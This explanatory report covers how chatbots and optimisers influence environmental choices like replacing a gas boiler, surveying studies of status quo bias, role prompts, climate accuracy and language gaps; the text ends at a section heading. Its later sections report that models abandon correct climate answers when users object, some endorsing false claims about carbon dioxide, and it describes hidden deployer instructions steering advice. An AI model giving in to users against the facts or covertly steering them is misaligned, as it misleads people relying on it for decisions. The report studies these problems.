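# How AI advice, persuasion and optimisation influence environmental decisions

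## Where AI enters environmental decisions

An environmental decision is a choice by a person, a firm or a public body that changes resource use, emissions, pollution or habitats. Examples range from choosing dinner to licensing a power station. Artificial intelligence (AI) now influences such choices, mostly through two kinds of program. A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and is the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. An optimiser picks actions to maximise or minimise a stated quantity, such as cost, fuel or discomfort. Thermostats and route planners may contain one. An ordinary decision, such as how to replace a broken gas boiler, can involve both kinds of program.

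### One broken boiler

Three in four UK households heat mainly with a gas boiler, according to a survey that the energy ministry, DESNZ (2026), ran in November and December 2025. In the same survey, 54% said they would replace their heating only when it deteriorated or broke down, while only 13% would consider replacing it while it still worked. So the decision typically starts when the heating is failing or has failed. The main low-carbon alternative to a gas boiler is a heat pump, an electric device that draws heat from the outside air or the ground.

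The householder first asks something like "what should I get, and who can fit it this week?", and most already lean towards an answer. *From panic to planned*, a report by the British consumer organisation Which?, found that 76% of homeowners with older systems would choose another gas boiler if theirs failed tomorrow, while 15% would consider a heat pump. It also found that 68% had received no advice on replacement. Among people who had recently bought new heating, 35% had asked a heating engineer, and an engineer who fits only gas boilers has a commercial reason to recommend one. A chatbot therefore faces fairly weak competition as a source of advice.

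The householder might ask a chatbot. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of advice on matters such as careers and investments, notes that models often give ranked lists with assertive justifications. Someone without hot water may not read far down such a list. AI advice can also reach the householder through a tradesperson. Nesta, a British innovation charity, built an early chatbot called Installer Pal that answers heat pump installers' technical questions from a database of manuals. A homeowner whose installer used it would hear the advice as the installer's opinion and never see the software.

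When a household then chooses a product, a shopping site or AI search tool may rank the boilers and heat pumps, and a seller may have paid for a place in that ranking. A manufacturer's or local council's chatbot might also try to persuade the household. For example, it could respond to concerns about installation cost, an objection that 51% of reluctant owner-occupiers gave DESNZ, with figures for that particular house.

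Once the new heating system is installed, software may run it. A smart thermostat or an energy supplier's app can shift heating to cheaper hours, and the householder can override its settings.

Public bodies had shaped these choices before the boiler failed. The UK government offers grants towards heat pumps and sets targets for boiler manufacturers, but it has not required owners of existing homes to switch. An official might use an LLM to summarise the evidence on grant levels, and a trade association might use one to draft its reply to a consultation. AI can also explain the rules to the people they affect. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots in which more than 10,000 users asked an AI assistant 26,000 questions about government services, from tax to visas. Our householder could use a similar tool to find out whether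 a grant applies.

A household's spring energy bill depends on its appliances, tariff, thermostat settings and habits, as well as the weather. AI may have influenced most of these, but the bill does not show which ones.

### Planning, persuasion and optimisation

AI performs three functions in environmental decisions: planning, persuasion and optimisation. In planning, it proposes or compares courses of action, such as repairing a boiler, replacing it like for like, or buying a heat pump and changing the radiators. In persuasion, it uses reasons, information or appeals to change what someone believes or intends, and so perhaps what they do. In optimisation, it selects or executes an action to meet a stated objective, such as keeping the living room at 20°C for the least money.

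A single AI product can advise, persuade and optimise. For example, an energy supplier's app could compare heating systems, make the case for a heat pump, and run the pump after the sale. Even one sentence can both advise and persuade, since "a heat pump would save you £200 a year" compares two options and recommends one.

Separating the functions is still useful because they fail in different ways. A plan can fail by omitting the best option. Persuasion can succeed with a false claim. An optimiser can meet its target exactly, and checking its arithmetic will not reveal that the target was a poor one.

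### How a chatbot comes to favour an answer

An LLM builds its reply a word or part of a word at a time, using probabilities learned from its training text. If most of what people have written about broken boilers ends with a new boiler, the model is more likely to suggest one. Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Greener Than Humans?* that models trained on past text are less likely to produce solutions that the text does not contain. This is a handicap in heating, where the recommended technology is changing.

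Developers then have people compare the model's answers, and train it further towards the ones they prefer. They usually do this with a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to take the actions that earn the most reward. Here the reward stands in for the raters' approval. Raters tend to like answers that agree with them, and Kunkel and colleagues cite evidence that this pushes models towards sycophancy, the tendency to change an answer to agree with the user. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a study of online advice, treats training on human ratings as a plausible source of the validating, heavily hedged tone of many chatbots.

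It is plausible that both the training text and the ratings used in later training shape a model's answers, but outsiders rarely see either, so they cannot say how much each contributes. Some indirect evidence suggests that the later training matters. Kunkel and colleagues put questions from a German environmental survey to 31 models and found no systematic link between the answers and a model's size or country of origin. But variants of one open model that shared a base and were tuned differently gave noticeably different answers.

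A company that deploys a chatbot can also influence its answers by giving it instructions before the conversation, such as what role to play or which products to discuss. Users normally do not see these instructions. Kunkel and colleagues tested a mild version of this on three models, using opening lines such as "You are a CFO". They scored the answers from 0 to 10 on environmental concern and on environmental thinking, then measured how far each model moved from its usual position on the two scales combined. Across six professional roles, the average shift was 2.0 points for Grok 4.1, 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.3 for GPT-5.2. A two-point shift is large, because all the models in the study scored between about 6 and 10 without a role. The study shows that a short instruction can change environmental answers, but it used fixed-choice survey questions and did not tell the models to sell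 anything, so it cannot be used to estimate how a boiler maker's instruction would change heating advice.

### How an objective decides what an optimiser ignores

An optimiser has no habits of this sort. Its designer writes down a quantity, and the program searches for the action that makes it smallest or largest. For a heat pump the quantity might be

total = Σ (price × electricity used + w × discomfort)

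where the sum runs over the hours of the day, discomfort measures how far the room is from the chosen temperature, and w sets how much money a degree of discomfort is worth. Carbon does not appear, so carbon cannot affect the result, except where cheap hours happen to be clean ones.

In a hypothetical example, a heat pump needs 5 kWh of electricity to heat a water tank and can run at 2 a.m. or 2 p.m. with no difference in comfort. At night, electricity costs 10p and causes 200 g of carbon dioxide emissions per kWh, so the run costs 50p and emits 1 kg. In the afternoon, when the sun is out, the figures are 12p and 80 g, so the run costs 60p and emits 0.4 kg. A program that minimises cost runs the pump at night, which saves 10p but emits an extra 0.6 kg of carbon dioxide.

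The designer could add a carbon charge to the formula. The choice would change only if the charge exceeded 10p per 0.6 kg, or about £167 a tonne. Kunkel and colleagues quote figures on either side of that threshold. Permits in the European Union's emissions trading system sold for an average of about €73 a tonne in 2025, and the German Environment Agency puts the climate damage from a tonne at €300. The pump would still run at night with the permit price in the formula, but would run in the afternoon with the damage estimate. The engineering is the same in both cases, so the timing depends on someone's judgement about what a tonne of carbon dioxide is worth, even if they made that judgement only by leaving the charge out.

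### What counts as influence

Believing that heat pumps work in old houses is weak evidence that someone will say they plan to buy one, and saying so is weak evidence that they will buy one. DESNZ found that 22% of owner-occupiers either had an air source heat pump or were likely to install one at their next replacement, but only 3% used a heat pump as their main heating. Part of that gap is timing, since most of the boilers in question have not failed yet. Until they do, nobody will know how much of the rest comes from people who won't follow through on their plans.

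Studies of AI advice often measure only what people say they will do. In one role-play experiment, people discussed home energy use with ChatGPT and then completed a questionnaire, printed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026). It asked them to rate their own understanding and to say whether they would manage their energy this way. These are fair questions about belief and intention, but they don't measure actual energy use, as a meter reading would.

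Influence can also be accidental or deliberate. A chatbot may favour gas boilers only because its training text did, and it can show status quo bias (preferring an option because it is the existing one) without anyone intending it. Steering is the wider term for shifting choices towards an outcome set by someone other than the chooser, through argument, ranking, framing or defaults. A default is the option that takes effect, or comes first, unless the person chooses otherwise. A household may end up with the same boiler whether the influence was accidental or deliberate, but the remedies differ. A developer can correct a bias learned from training text, while a paid preference will persist as long as someone pays for it.

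Advice can be steered openly or covertly. Most people can guess why a gas fitter favours gas, but a chatbot's instructions are harder to guess. Users seem to suspect bias, but general suspicion doesn't tell them which answers a sponsor paid for. Which?'s *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools* reports that only 30% of the AI search tool users surveyed in September 2025 thought the tools were independent or unbiased to a reasonable or great extent.

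The hardest distinction is between what happened after people used an AI system and what happened because of it. The system's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). The gap can be wide even for advice on paper, such as the UK's energy performance certificates, which rate a home's efficiency and recommend improvements. Of the people who remembered seeing those recommendations, 65% told DESNZ that they had then made changes, but only 36% credited the certificate even partly when asked whether they would have made the changes anyway. That removes nearly half of the apparent effect, and the rest still depends on people's memory of their own motives.

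The same caution applies to boiler research by the consumer organisation Which?. Among recent buyers of heating, 44% said they would consider a heat pump, rising to 85% among the 92 who had come across information about heat pumps while researching. The information may well have raised interest, as Which? infers, but people who already like the idea of a heat pump are also the most likely to find such information. A chatbot company would face the same problem if it counted its users' later heat pump purchases.

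### How many people ask

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) cites a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC in which 58% of the British public had used an LLM and 35% did so at least weekly. In the paper's own survey of 2,002 adults, from December 2025, 93% had used one. That survey recruited through an online panel, and 59% of respondents had degrees, so the Ipsos figure is the safer guide to the population. Between 63% and 70% of respondents to the paper's survey trusted LLM information at least somewhat on each of five subjects, including climate change.

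A Which? survey of 4,189 UK adults found that 51% used AI search tools in their personal lives to look for products, services and advice. Of those users, 55% sought knowledge or advice on a subject, or about 28% of all adults surveyed. Traditional search was still more common, with 82% using it at least a few times a week, compared with 24% for AI search.

In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that about four in ten used chatbots to search for information. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* also points to this kind of use, summarising a study of conversation records in which practical guidance made up around 29% of use. That category includes everything from workout plans to tutoring, so it does not show how often people ask about boilers.

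HomeServe's *Over 12 million UK adults rely on AI* reports that 23% of UK adults surveyed had used AI to look up instructions for home maintenance or repairs. HomeServe sells home repair cover, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and fixing a leak is a different task from choosing a heating system.

There seems to be no good figure for how many people use LLMs for energy decisions. *Quantifying prevalence of use and biases in energy-related advice*, a project outline from the Energy Demand Research Centre (EDRC), a British academic body, calls this use "under-examined". The project was to deliver a UK survey by mid-2026, but no results appear to be public yet. In its heating survey, the UK energy ministry (DESNZ) asked whom people would trust for advice on a new heating system. The most common answer was their own research, at 49%, just ahead of a tradesperson at 46%. The ministry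 gave online searches and reading reviews as examples of such research. Some of those people presumably meant a chatbot, but the answers do not show how many.

Figures for officials are even scarcer. Enock and Margetts write that generative AI was already in widespread use among UK public sector workers by 2024, and Anthropocene Magazine reports that decision-makers at all levels of government increasingly ask LLMs for advice, but neither source gives a percentage. In the United States, 38% of employed adults told Pew Research Center that they used chatbots for tasks at work. That figure covers every kind of job and task, including tidying up a memo, so it doesn't show how many officials ask chatbots about policy decisions, such as how large a heat pump grant should be.

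## What chatbots recommend when people ask for advice

Researchers usually test what chatbots recommend with an output audit, in which they send controlled prompts to a model and analyse the answers. This requires neither human subjects nor data on how many people ask chatbots for advice. In 2026 Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo in Canada published one such audit, *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*. They wrote 7,548 queries about recipes, home heating, cars and policy, and put each to at least six of 11 models, for a total of 54,888 prompts. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) presents the paper as the first to look for status quo bias in climate advice.

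### Recipes, heating and cars

The audit found less bias than its title suggests in two of the three everyday choices. Anthropocene Magazine reports that 36% of the suggested recipes were vegetarian and another 4% vegan, and 21% of heating recommendations were heat pumps. Wynes and his co-authors saw no strong sign of status quo bias in either result, according to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a news account of the paper.

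That reading seems fair. Two in five of the suggested recipes contain no meat. A chatbot that recommended a heat pump 21% of the time would still recommend another system to about four people in five, but 21% is well above the share of British owner-occupiers who mainly heat their homes with one, which is about 3%. Status quo bias should also have little effect on recipe requests, because the person asking is not deciding whether to replace something they already have.

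The car results look more like a bias but are harder to interpret. The models were about four times as likely to suggest an electric vehicle (EV) when a pretend user's old car was electric, though the authors call this finding tentative. The models also recommended EVs more often to users who said they lived in Norway, where EV sales are very high, than to users who said they lived in Canada. In both countries, they recommended EVs less often than people already buy them, which Wynes says is true in almost every jurisdiction.

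### The same policy question, asked both ways

The policy questions were the controlled part of the audit. Wynes and his co-authors built 24 scenarios that each set emissions against one of four concerns (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms or equality), using three user roles and two phrasings for each concern. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% in one-point steps and asked about each size twice, once with the policy as a new proposal and once with it already in force. This produced 4,800 prompts per model and 28,800 answers from six models. A separate AI model sorted the answers into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one author checked a sample by hand.

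ScholarPeer describes one pair of scenarios. In the first, a political staffer is considering a rule that would pause wind turbines during bird migration, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against the rule. In the second, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it. The same chatbot advises keeping the pause.

The birds, the turbines and the 1% are the same in both versions, so a chatbot that weighs the trade-off consistently should recommend the same policy both times. Someone who saw only one answer could easily mistake rejecting the new pause for concern about the climate, or keeping the old one for concern about birds.

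| What guides the answer | Introduce the pause? | Repeal the pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions matter more | No | Yes |
| Birds matter more | Yes | No |
| Keep whatever is in place | No | No |

The chatbots' answers fit the last row. Across all scenarios, the models backed a policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. These figures average 52%, so the models had no strong overall leaning for or against the policies. Anthropocene Magazine adds that the bias towards existing policies appeared whether the policy helped or harmed the climate. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

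News coverage of the audit leads with a bigger number, 7.5. Anthropocene Magazine words it as the models being 7.5 times more likely to recommend staying the course, but the figure is a ratio of odds, and odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening:

existing policy: 0.70 / 0.30 ≈ 2.33

new policy: 0.34 / 0.66 ≈ 0.52

ratio: 2.33 / 0.52 ≈ 4.5

The published ratio of 7.5 is higher than this pooled figure, presumably because it comes from a statistical model that compares answers within the same scenario and chatbot, which tends to raise it. In plain terms, the chatbots were about twice as likely to back a policy that already existed.

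The "keep whatever is in place" row of the table consists of two "no" answers, so a general tendency to answer "no" could also explain it. Some models do seem to have this tendency. 404 Media describes an experiment in which researchers gave four LLMs moral scenarios adapted from human psychology studies and found that they tended to answer "no" when asked whether they approved of a choice. The University of Waterloo describes the audited models saying "yes" to proceeding with existing plans, so some of the audit's prompts may have avoided the problem.

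*Status quo bias* entered economics through a 1988 study by Samuelson and Zeckhauser. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) reruns one of that study's problems on AI models. Each of 24 simulated people had to divide a transport safety budget between highways and cars, choosing one of four splits. Each split was the present budget in one version of the problem, so 60–40 was "maintain present budget amounts" in one version and a proposed change in another. All the models showed considerable status quo bias, though GPT-4o showed less. None of the four options was a "no", so a tendency to answer "no" cannot explain the result. The problem also has nothing to do with climate, so the preference for existing arrangements is probably both real and general.

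### Small steps and missing investors

Reversed questions compare only the options the researcher has written into them, so they cannot show what a chatbot leaves out when someone asks an open question, such as who is to blame for climate change or what to do about it. Hamish van der Ven of the University of British Columbia and five co-authors studied such omissions in *Does artificial intelligence bias perceptions of environmental challenges?*, published in December 2024. They used 14 prompts for each of nine environmental problems, from climate change to ocean acidification, covering causes, vulnerable groups and solutions. The German technology magazine t3n, in *ChatGPT, Deepseek, Llama, Claude*, puts the total at about 1,500 answers.

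The chatbots' answers favoured existing measures, such as emissions taxes and education. No chatbot mentioned degrowth, the idea of deliberately reducing production and consumption. Their lists of vulnerable groups often left out women and people of colour. Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025) reports that the chatbots named governments as most to blame. t3n reports that they named companies alongside governments, but rarely mentioned investors, who came up less often than private individuals.

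Leaving out investors is more clearly a fault than leaving out degrowth. It gives an incomplete account of who pays for polluting projects, whereas many people who take climate change seriously reject degrowth, and a chatbot could reasonably stick to policies with wider support. The label "incremental" is also loose, since it covers an emissions tax, which could be very small or very large.

The models are also old. The researchers questioned two versions each of ChatGPT and Claude in July 2023, more than three years ago. The magazine t3n later put the climate prompts to Llama 3.2, a newer model from Meta, and reported similar answers, but this informal check is weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

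### Greener than the average German

Surveys of the models' attitudes seem to suggest the opposite. The 31-model study by Kunkel and colleagues, which also provided the evidence on role instructions, compared the models with 2,552 German adults who took a national environmental survey in 2024. It used 17 statements, seven about how people feel about the environment and ten about how they think about it. Nineteen models scored above the German average on both scales, and four scored below it on both. The differences were usually modest. Twenty-two models fell within one standard deviation of the German average, a range that covers about 68% of Germans.

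The researchers also asked about behaviour, with statements such as "I should heat with a heat pump" and questions such as how much meat to eat in a week. They then estimated how much carbon a person would save by following the answers. The estimates ranged from less than 1 tonne to about 5 tonnes a year, depending on the model. They assume the person has emissions to cut, whereas someone who has always cycled, for example, would save nothing by switching to an electric car.

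A tendency to agree with statements may inflate some of these results. All nine behaviour statements recommend the green option, so a model that agrees with most of what it reads would appear green. The feelings and thinking scales should be less affected because they also include statements that express the opposite view, such as that people greatly exaggerate the consequences of climate change.

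### How both results can be true

The two studies gave models different tasks. In one, the model gives a number for how much it agrees with "I should heat with a heat pump". That statement names the green option but doesn't mention a gas boiler, the price or the week without hot water. When a householder asks "what should I get?", the model has to suggest options and rank them. A model can easily agree that heat pumps are a good idea and still list a gas boiler first.

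The answer format widened that gap, because Kunkel and colleagues told the models to reply with a single number and no explanation, which they acknowledge may lose some nuance. Someone asking for advice normally gets several paragraphs, where a heat pump can be the fourth suggestion and come with two warnings.

Policy questions also involve a trade-off. Nearly any model will answer yes when asked whether environmental protection improves quality of life, but that answer doesn't determine which of the two environmental goods in the turbine question should take priority.

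The same split may also appear in the attitude study. When asked to price a tonne of carbon dioxide, most models gave between €50 and €200, well under the German Environment Agency's damage estimate of €300. Eleven gave €100 or less, which is roughly the current price of emissions permits. The models may have been repeating that price, but Kunkel and colleagues warn against reading much into these answers because models handle large numbers badly.

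Nobody appears to have asked the same models both kinds of question, so differences in the models, languages and countries could also explain part of the contrast.

### Where the bias might come from

Wynes and his co-authors suggest that the models' training text may be out of date. A model trained on text from when few people drove electric cars would recommend too few of them, which fits the gap between recommendations and sales. Researchers could check this by comparing each model's advice with sales in the year its training text ends. If the text is the cause, most of the gap should disappear.

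Out-of-date facts cannot explain the policy results. Each version of the prompt specifies whether the turbine pause is in force, and old facts about birds or turbines would not make a chatbot reject the pause in one version and defend it in the other.

Training text could still matter in another way, by passing on people's own habits. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) offers some support. It tested ChatGPT for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, which is a common explanation of why people cling to what they have. By default, ChatGPT weighed losses only about 10% more heavily than gains. After the researchers showed it a report of a human experiment, its choices moved towards the bias in the report, about as strongly when the report covered fewer than 50 people as when it covered more than 10,000. So models will copy human biases quite uncritically when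 a prompt describes them. The idea that they absorb status quo bias from training text in the same way is still a guess.

The car recommendations may differ because chatbots adapt to the user. Kunkel and colleagues found that a short self-description, such as "I am the CFO of a large corporation", changed a model's environmental scores by an average of 1.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.6 for Grok 4.1 and 0.7 for GPT-5.2. But recommending an EV to someone who has owned one may also be sensible, since that person probably has somewhere to charge it. A fairer test would give both users a home charger and vary only their previous car.

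On policy questions, a chatbot that adapts its advice to the user could favour either repealing a rule or keeping it. It might recommend repeal because a staffer who asks about repealing a rule may want to do so. It might instead defend the rule if it treats the rule as the work of the staffer's own government, which the staffer would want to hear was right. Saying in the question that the previous government made the rule would help to distinguish these two effects.

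In the moral dilemmas that PsyPost describes, models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing, even when acting would have helped more people. Psychologists call this omission bias. For example, when asked whether to legalise a controversial practice that would benefit public health, the models leaned towards leaving the law unchanged.

In the turbine pair, doing nothing always preserves the existing policy, so the answers can't show whether the model is biased towards inaction or towards the existing policy. Testing a policy with an expiry date would distinguish these biases. If the pause lapses on Friday unless a minister renews it, a model biased towards inaction would recommend letting it lapse, while a model biased towards the existing policy would recommend renewing it.

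### When caution is good advice

The Waterloo researchers don't want developers to remove status quo bias altogether. Wynes says favouring the familiar may be very good in some cases, such as proven medical advice. The same applies to heating, because a chatbot hasn't seen the radiators or the fuse box, and the householder pays if it wrongly recommends a heat pump.

Changing a policy also takes effort, because officials have to write new rules and firms have to adjust to them. It can therefore be reasonable to keep a policy that nobody would now introduce. If a chatbot accepted the turbine pause up to some maximum loss of emissions savings, the audit's averages would correspond to a limit of 34% for a new pause and 70% for an existing one. At any loss between those limits, its advice would depend entirely on whether the pause was already in force. Operators can start and stop a pause fairly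 easily, so a 36-point difference looks far too large to justify by the effort of switching. Real answers won't have followed such exact limits, but the gap is too big for prudence alone to explain.

The paper's main concern is that today's arrangements produce high emissions, so advice that tends to preserve them works against the climate. This is right for cars and boilers, but for policy it depends on the country, because the same tendency would favour keeping an existing carbon tax.

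It's also unclear whether an official would do better by asking a colleague, since the Waterloo audit doesn't settle whether chatbots or people are more biased towards the status quo. Andersson, Timmons and colleagues ran four experiments in which large national samples judged town layouts designed to promote walking and cycling, and found that status quo bias was a strong obstacle to climate policy among people too.

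### What a neutral recommendation would be

Calling advice biased implies a neutral standard to compare it with. Current sales are a poor choice of standard, though the complaint that chatbots recommend too few EVs relies on them. If every chatbot matched last year's market and enough people followed the advice, the market would stop changing. We also can't work out from EVs' national share of sales whether a particular driver should buy one.

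Chatbot advice can also be judged against expert opinion. *Comparing advice on climate policy* compared ChatGPT's answers with a global survey of climate policy experts and found them, with a few exceptions, informative and of high quality. It also found ChatGPT less biased than experts from various disciplines. This shows the difficulty of using expert opinion as a standard, since it depends on which experts fill in the survey.

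Consistency is a lower standard. A chatbot's advice on the turbine pause shouldn't change merely because the pause already exists, unless the chatbot gives a reason, such as the cost of switching. A chatbot could meet this standard and still give bad advice, but failing to meet it is a fault whatever one thinks about birds or emissions.

The best standard for judging advice to a household is probably the user's own aims. Someone who wants the lowest bills over 15 years may need a different system from someone who wants hot water within days, and a good answer would match each option to the aim it serves. It would also include a heat pump for a user who hadn't thought of one. Wynes suggests that users can prompt for such alternatives by asking the chatbot to make the case for doing something new.

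## How accurate climate answers are and how they bend to the user

A chatbot that tailors its advice to a user's aims should still get the facts right and keep to them when the user disagrees. *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* tested both. UNESCO, the United Nations (UN) agency for education and science, released the report with University College London (UCL) in November 2026 and presented it at COP31, that year's UN climate conference. The researchers tested up to 33 LLMs on nine sets of climate and environmental questions, two of which they built for the study, according to TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*. The number of models varied from test to test, so the scores are not always directly comparable.

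### Textbook facts and new evidence

The best models answered between 88% and 96% of textbook-style climate questions correctly, according to *AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026). *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that models could also write longer explanations that climate scientists judged comparable to PhD-level work. A good explanation can still rest on poor sources, so *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025), a test of open-ended climate questions, requires answers to show supporting evidence as well as sound knowledge.

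Models scored lower when they had to weigh evidence. When the UCL researchers asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim, the strongest models were right 71% to 77% of the time. If those were the only two answers allowed, guessing would score 50%, and the strongest models would be about halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

This kind of question takes judgement as well as knowledge of the science. If a user says that last winter was Britain's coldest for 20 years and asks whether that contradicts global warming, the model has to work out how much one winter in one country can show about a global trend over decades. People who bring a newspaper article or a friend's argument to a chatbot want this kind of judgement, so the lower score is probably the better guide to how accurate their answers will be.

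### Exaggerated impacts

Questions with one right answer can miss how far a model overstates or understates something. *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts* (Tamang, 2025) tested models on statements about climate impacts from the 2023 Synthesis Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The models frequently overestimated the impacts compared with the expert consensus, and did so more strongly when told to answer as a climate scientist. *Climate in the Machine*, a doctoral thesis that compared models from OpenAI's GPT family with expert ratings in the same IPCC report, also found systematic overestimation. The two may describe the same research, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

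According to the thesis, LLMs can amplify narratives from their training text. News stories about climate change tend to feature the worst outcomes, so this amplification is a plausible cause, though it is hard to prove from outside.

Overstatement is an error even when it favours climate action. A householder who is wrongly told that their street will flood within ten years may spend money on flood doors when loft insulation would have done more good. Overstatement also gives users who doubt climate science a real mistake to point to.

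### One policy or two

The UCL researchers asked the models 656 climate policy questions and checked the answers against En-ROADS, a climate and energy simulator from the non-profit Climate Interactive and the MIT Sloan business school. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reports that models identified the direction of a single policy's effect with up to 94.5% accuracy. The researchers also asked whether two policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. The models averaged 33.8% on those questions, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three answers.

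An example of the second kind of question involves a hypothetical home that needs 12,000 kWh of heat a year and has a gas boiler that emits 200 g of carbon dioxide per kWh of heat. A heat pump would supply the same heat using 4,000 kWh of electricity. There are two policies, one that pays for the heat pump and another that cuts the carbon dioxide emitted per kWh of electricity from 450 g to 50 g.

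| Policies in force | Heating emissions per year | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2,400 kg | – |
| Heat pump grant only | 1,800 kg | 600 kg |
| Clean electricity only | 2,400 kg | 0 kg |
| Both | 200 kg | 2,200 kg |

Separately, the two policies save a total of 600 kg, but together they save 2,200 kg, so the right answer is "more". The combined saving is larger because clean electricity removes most of a heat pump's emissions but doesn't reduce a gas boiler's. Cleaner electricity saves the same amount on the home's lights and fridge with either heating system, so they don't affect the comparison.

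Other pairs of policies overlap. A coal tax and a wind subsidy might each be enough to close the same power station, so together they would achieve less than the sum of their separate effects.

A model can correctly learn from its training text that heat pumps and clean electricity each cut emissions, but these facts aren't enough to work out how the two policies combine. Their combined effect depends on what each policy replaces and how far the other has already changed it, so finding it takes a calculation with figures for a particular energy system. If electricity in the example already emitted only 50 g per kWh, the extra saving from also cleaning it up completely would be 200 kg instead of 1,600 kg.

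Comparing 94.5% with 33.8% somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the first figure is a best score and the second an average. The average is still very poor, but it doesn't prove that the models were guessing. If the three answers were equally common, a model that always answered "more" would also score a third, and its developer would have a consistent bias to correct. The test also measures agreement with only one simulator, En-ROADS, and someone had to decide how small a difference counts as "the same".

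One remedy is to let a simulator do the calculation. *GCAM-Gym* (2026) connects programs to GCAM, a simulator that links economic decisions to climate outcomes, to search for a good path of global carbon prices. In one set-up, an LLM suggests where to start and a conventional search method takes over. The LLM doesn't have to predict the effects of a price path, because the simulator calculates them. Officials who use LLMs for policy analysis would be safer using this arrangement than asking a chatbot directly.

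### The same questions in 13 languages

The researchers also tested five models in 13 languages. According to Down To Earth, average accuracy was 88.6% in English and about the same in Spanish, French and Portuguese. Swahili had the lowest reported score, at 78.3%, while Urdu scored 81.4% and Hindi and Bengali each scored 83.6%. Leona Verdadero, UNESCO's lead author, told UN News that speakers of the lower-scoring languages live mainly in South Asia and East Africa and are very vulnerable to climate change.

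The report attributes the gaps partly to how much digital text exists in each language. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* adds that, according to the report, multilingual models do not reason first and then translate the result. A model that answers correctly in English may therefore answer incorrectly in Swahili.

The averages hide large differences between models. The gap between English and Swahili was under three percentage points for the most consistent model and more than 16 for the weakest. A Kenyan ministry choosing a chatbot for farmers should therefore ask for each model's Swahili score, because a good English score doesn't show how well a model will do in Swahili.

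### What happens when the user objects

The researchers tested 15 models for sycophancy by challenging climate answers that the models had got right. The challenges began with simple disagreement and moved on to claimed expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned some correct answers, whether the user claimed to be a climate scientist, a policy adviser or a sceptic, and accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Some models eventually endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

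About 80% of the concessions came at the first objection. Several news accounts exaggerated this. TechCentral.ie wrote that eight out of ten models changed their responses, and the report's own sentence, as Hindustan Times quotes it, could easily be read to mean that models gave up 80% of their correct answers. The fall in accuracy was too small for that. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right. Giving up 80% of its correct answers would lower its accuracy by 72 points. If it instead loses 33 correct answers under sustained disagreement, and 80% of those losses come at the first objection, it gives up about 26 answers then and seven later, and keeps 57. A user who objected once would overturn a correct answer nearly three times in ten.

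Mild disagreement always came first, when the answers that were easiest to change had not yet been challenged. The test therefore can't show that mild disagreement works better than fabricated evidence. In a separate single-exchange test, a false claim attributed to a supposed climate scientist reduced accuracy by up to 12.9 points.

IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* says the researchers partly blame training that rewards agreeable, validating answers. An Oxford experiment by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) offers some support. They report that training chatbots to sound warmer made them up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs. Because they changed the chatbots' manner themselves, their experiment is better evidence of a cause than a comparison between existing products would be.

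Models may sometimes yield to users out of uncertainty rather than sycophancy. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) examines how models' conformity varies with their uncertainty. If a model is only slightly more confident in the right answer than in a wrong one, a small push could change its answer. Yielding might be reasonable on a question at the edge of the model's knowledge, but uncertainty is a poor excuse for errors about carbon dioxide.

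A larger experiment, *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (October 2026), suggests the opposite for plain facts. It put eight LLMs through four-turn conversations covering 200 items, under 13 kinds of pressure, and graded 103,939 replies. The models conceded what the paper calls anchored facts only 1.3% of the time. The kind of task explained far more of the variation than the choice of model did, and the pressure tactic explained hardly any.

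A concession rate of 1.3% is hard to reconcile with the loss of about a third of correct climate answers. The UCL questions may have included more obscure facts, and the two studies may have used models of different strength. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* found that most concessions on hard items came from models that couldn't reliably solve them. If the same is true of climate questions, stronger models should keep more of their correct answers. The fall of 31 to 35 points can't be treated as a fixed property of chatbots until someone tests the same models on both sets of questions.

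Chatbots can also give in when a user keeps arguing. In *SPINE* (2026), a simulated user had to add a new argument, example or detail at every turn. In a test using questions built on a false premise, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro had given in on about half of them by the fifth turn and on 92% by the 25th. Few people will argue with a chatbot about the greenhouse effect for that long, but those who do may well get it to agree with them.

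### Answers that depend on who seems to be asking

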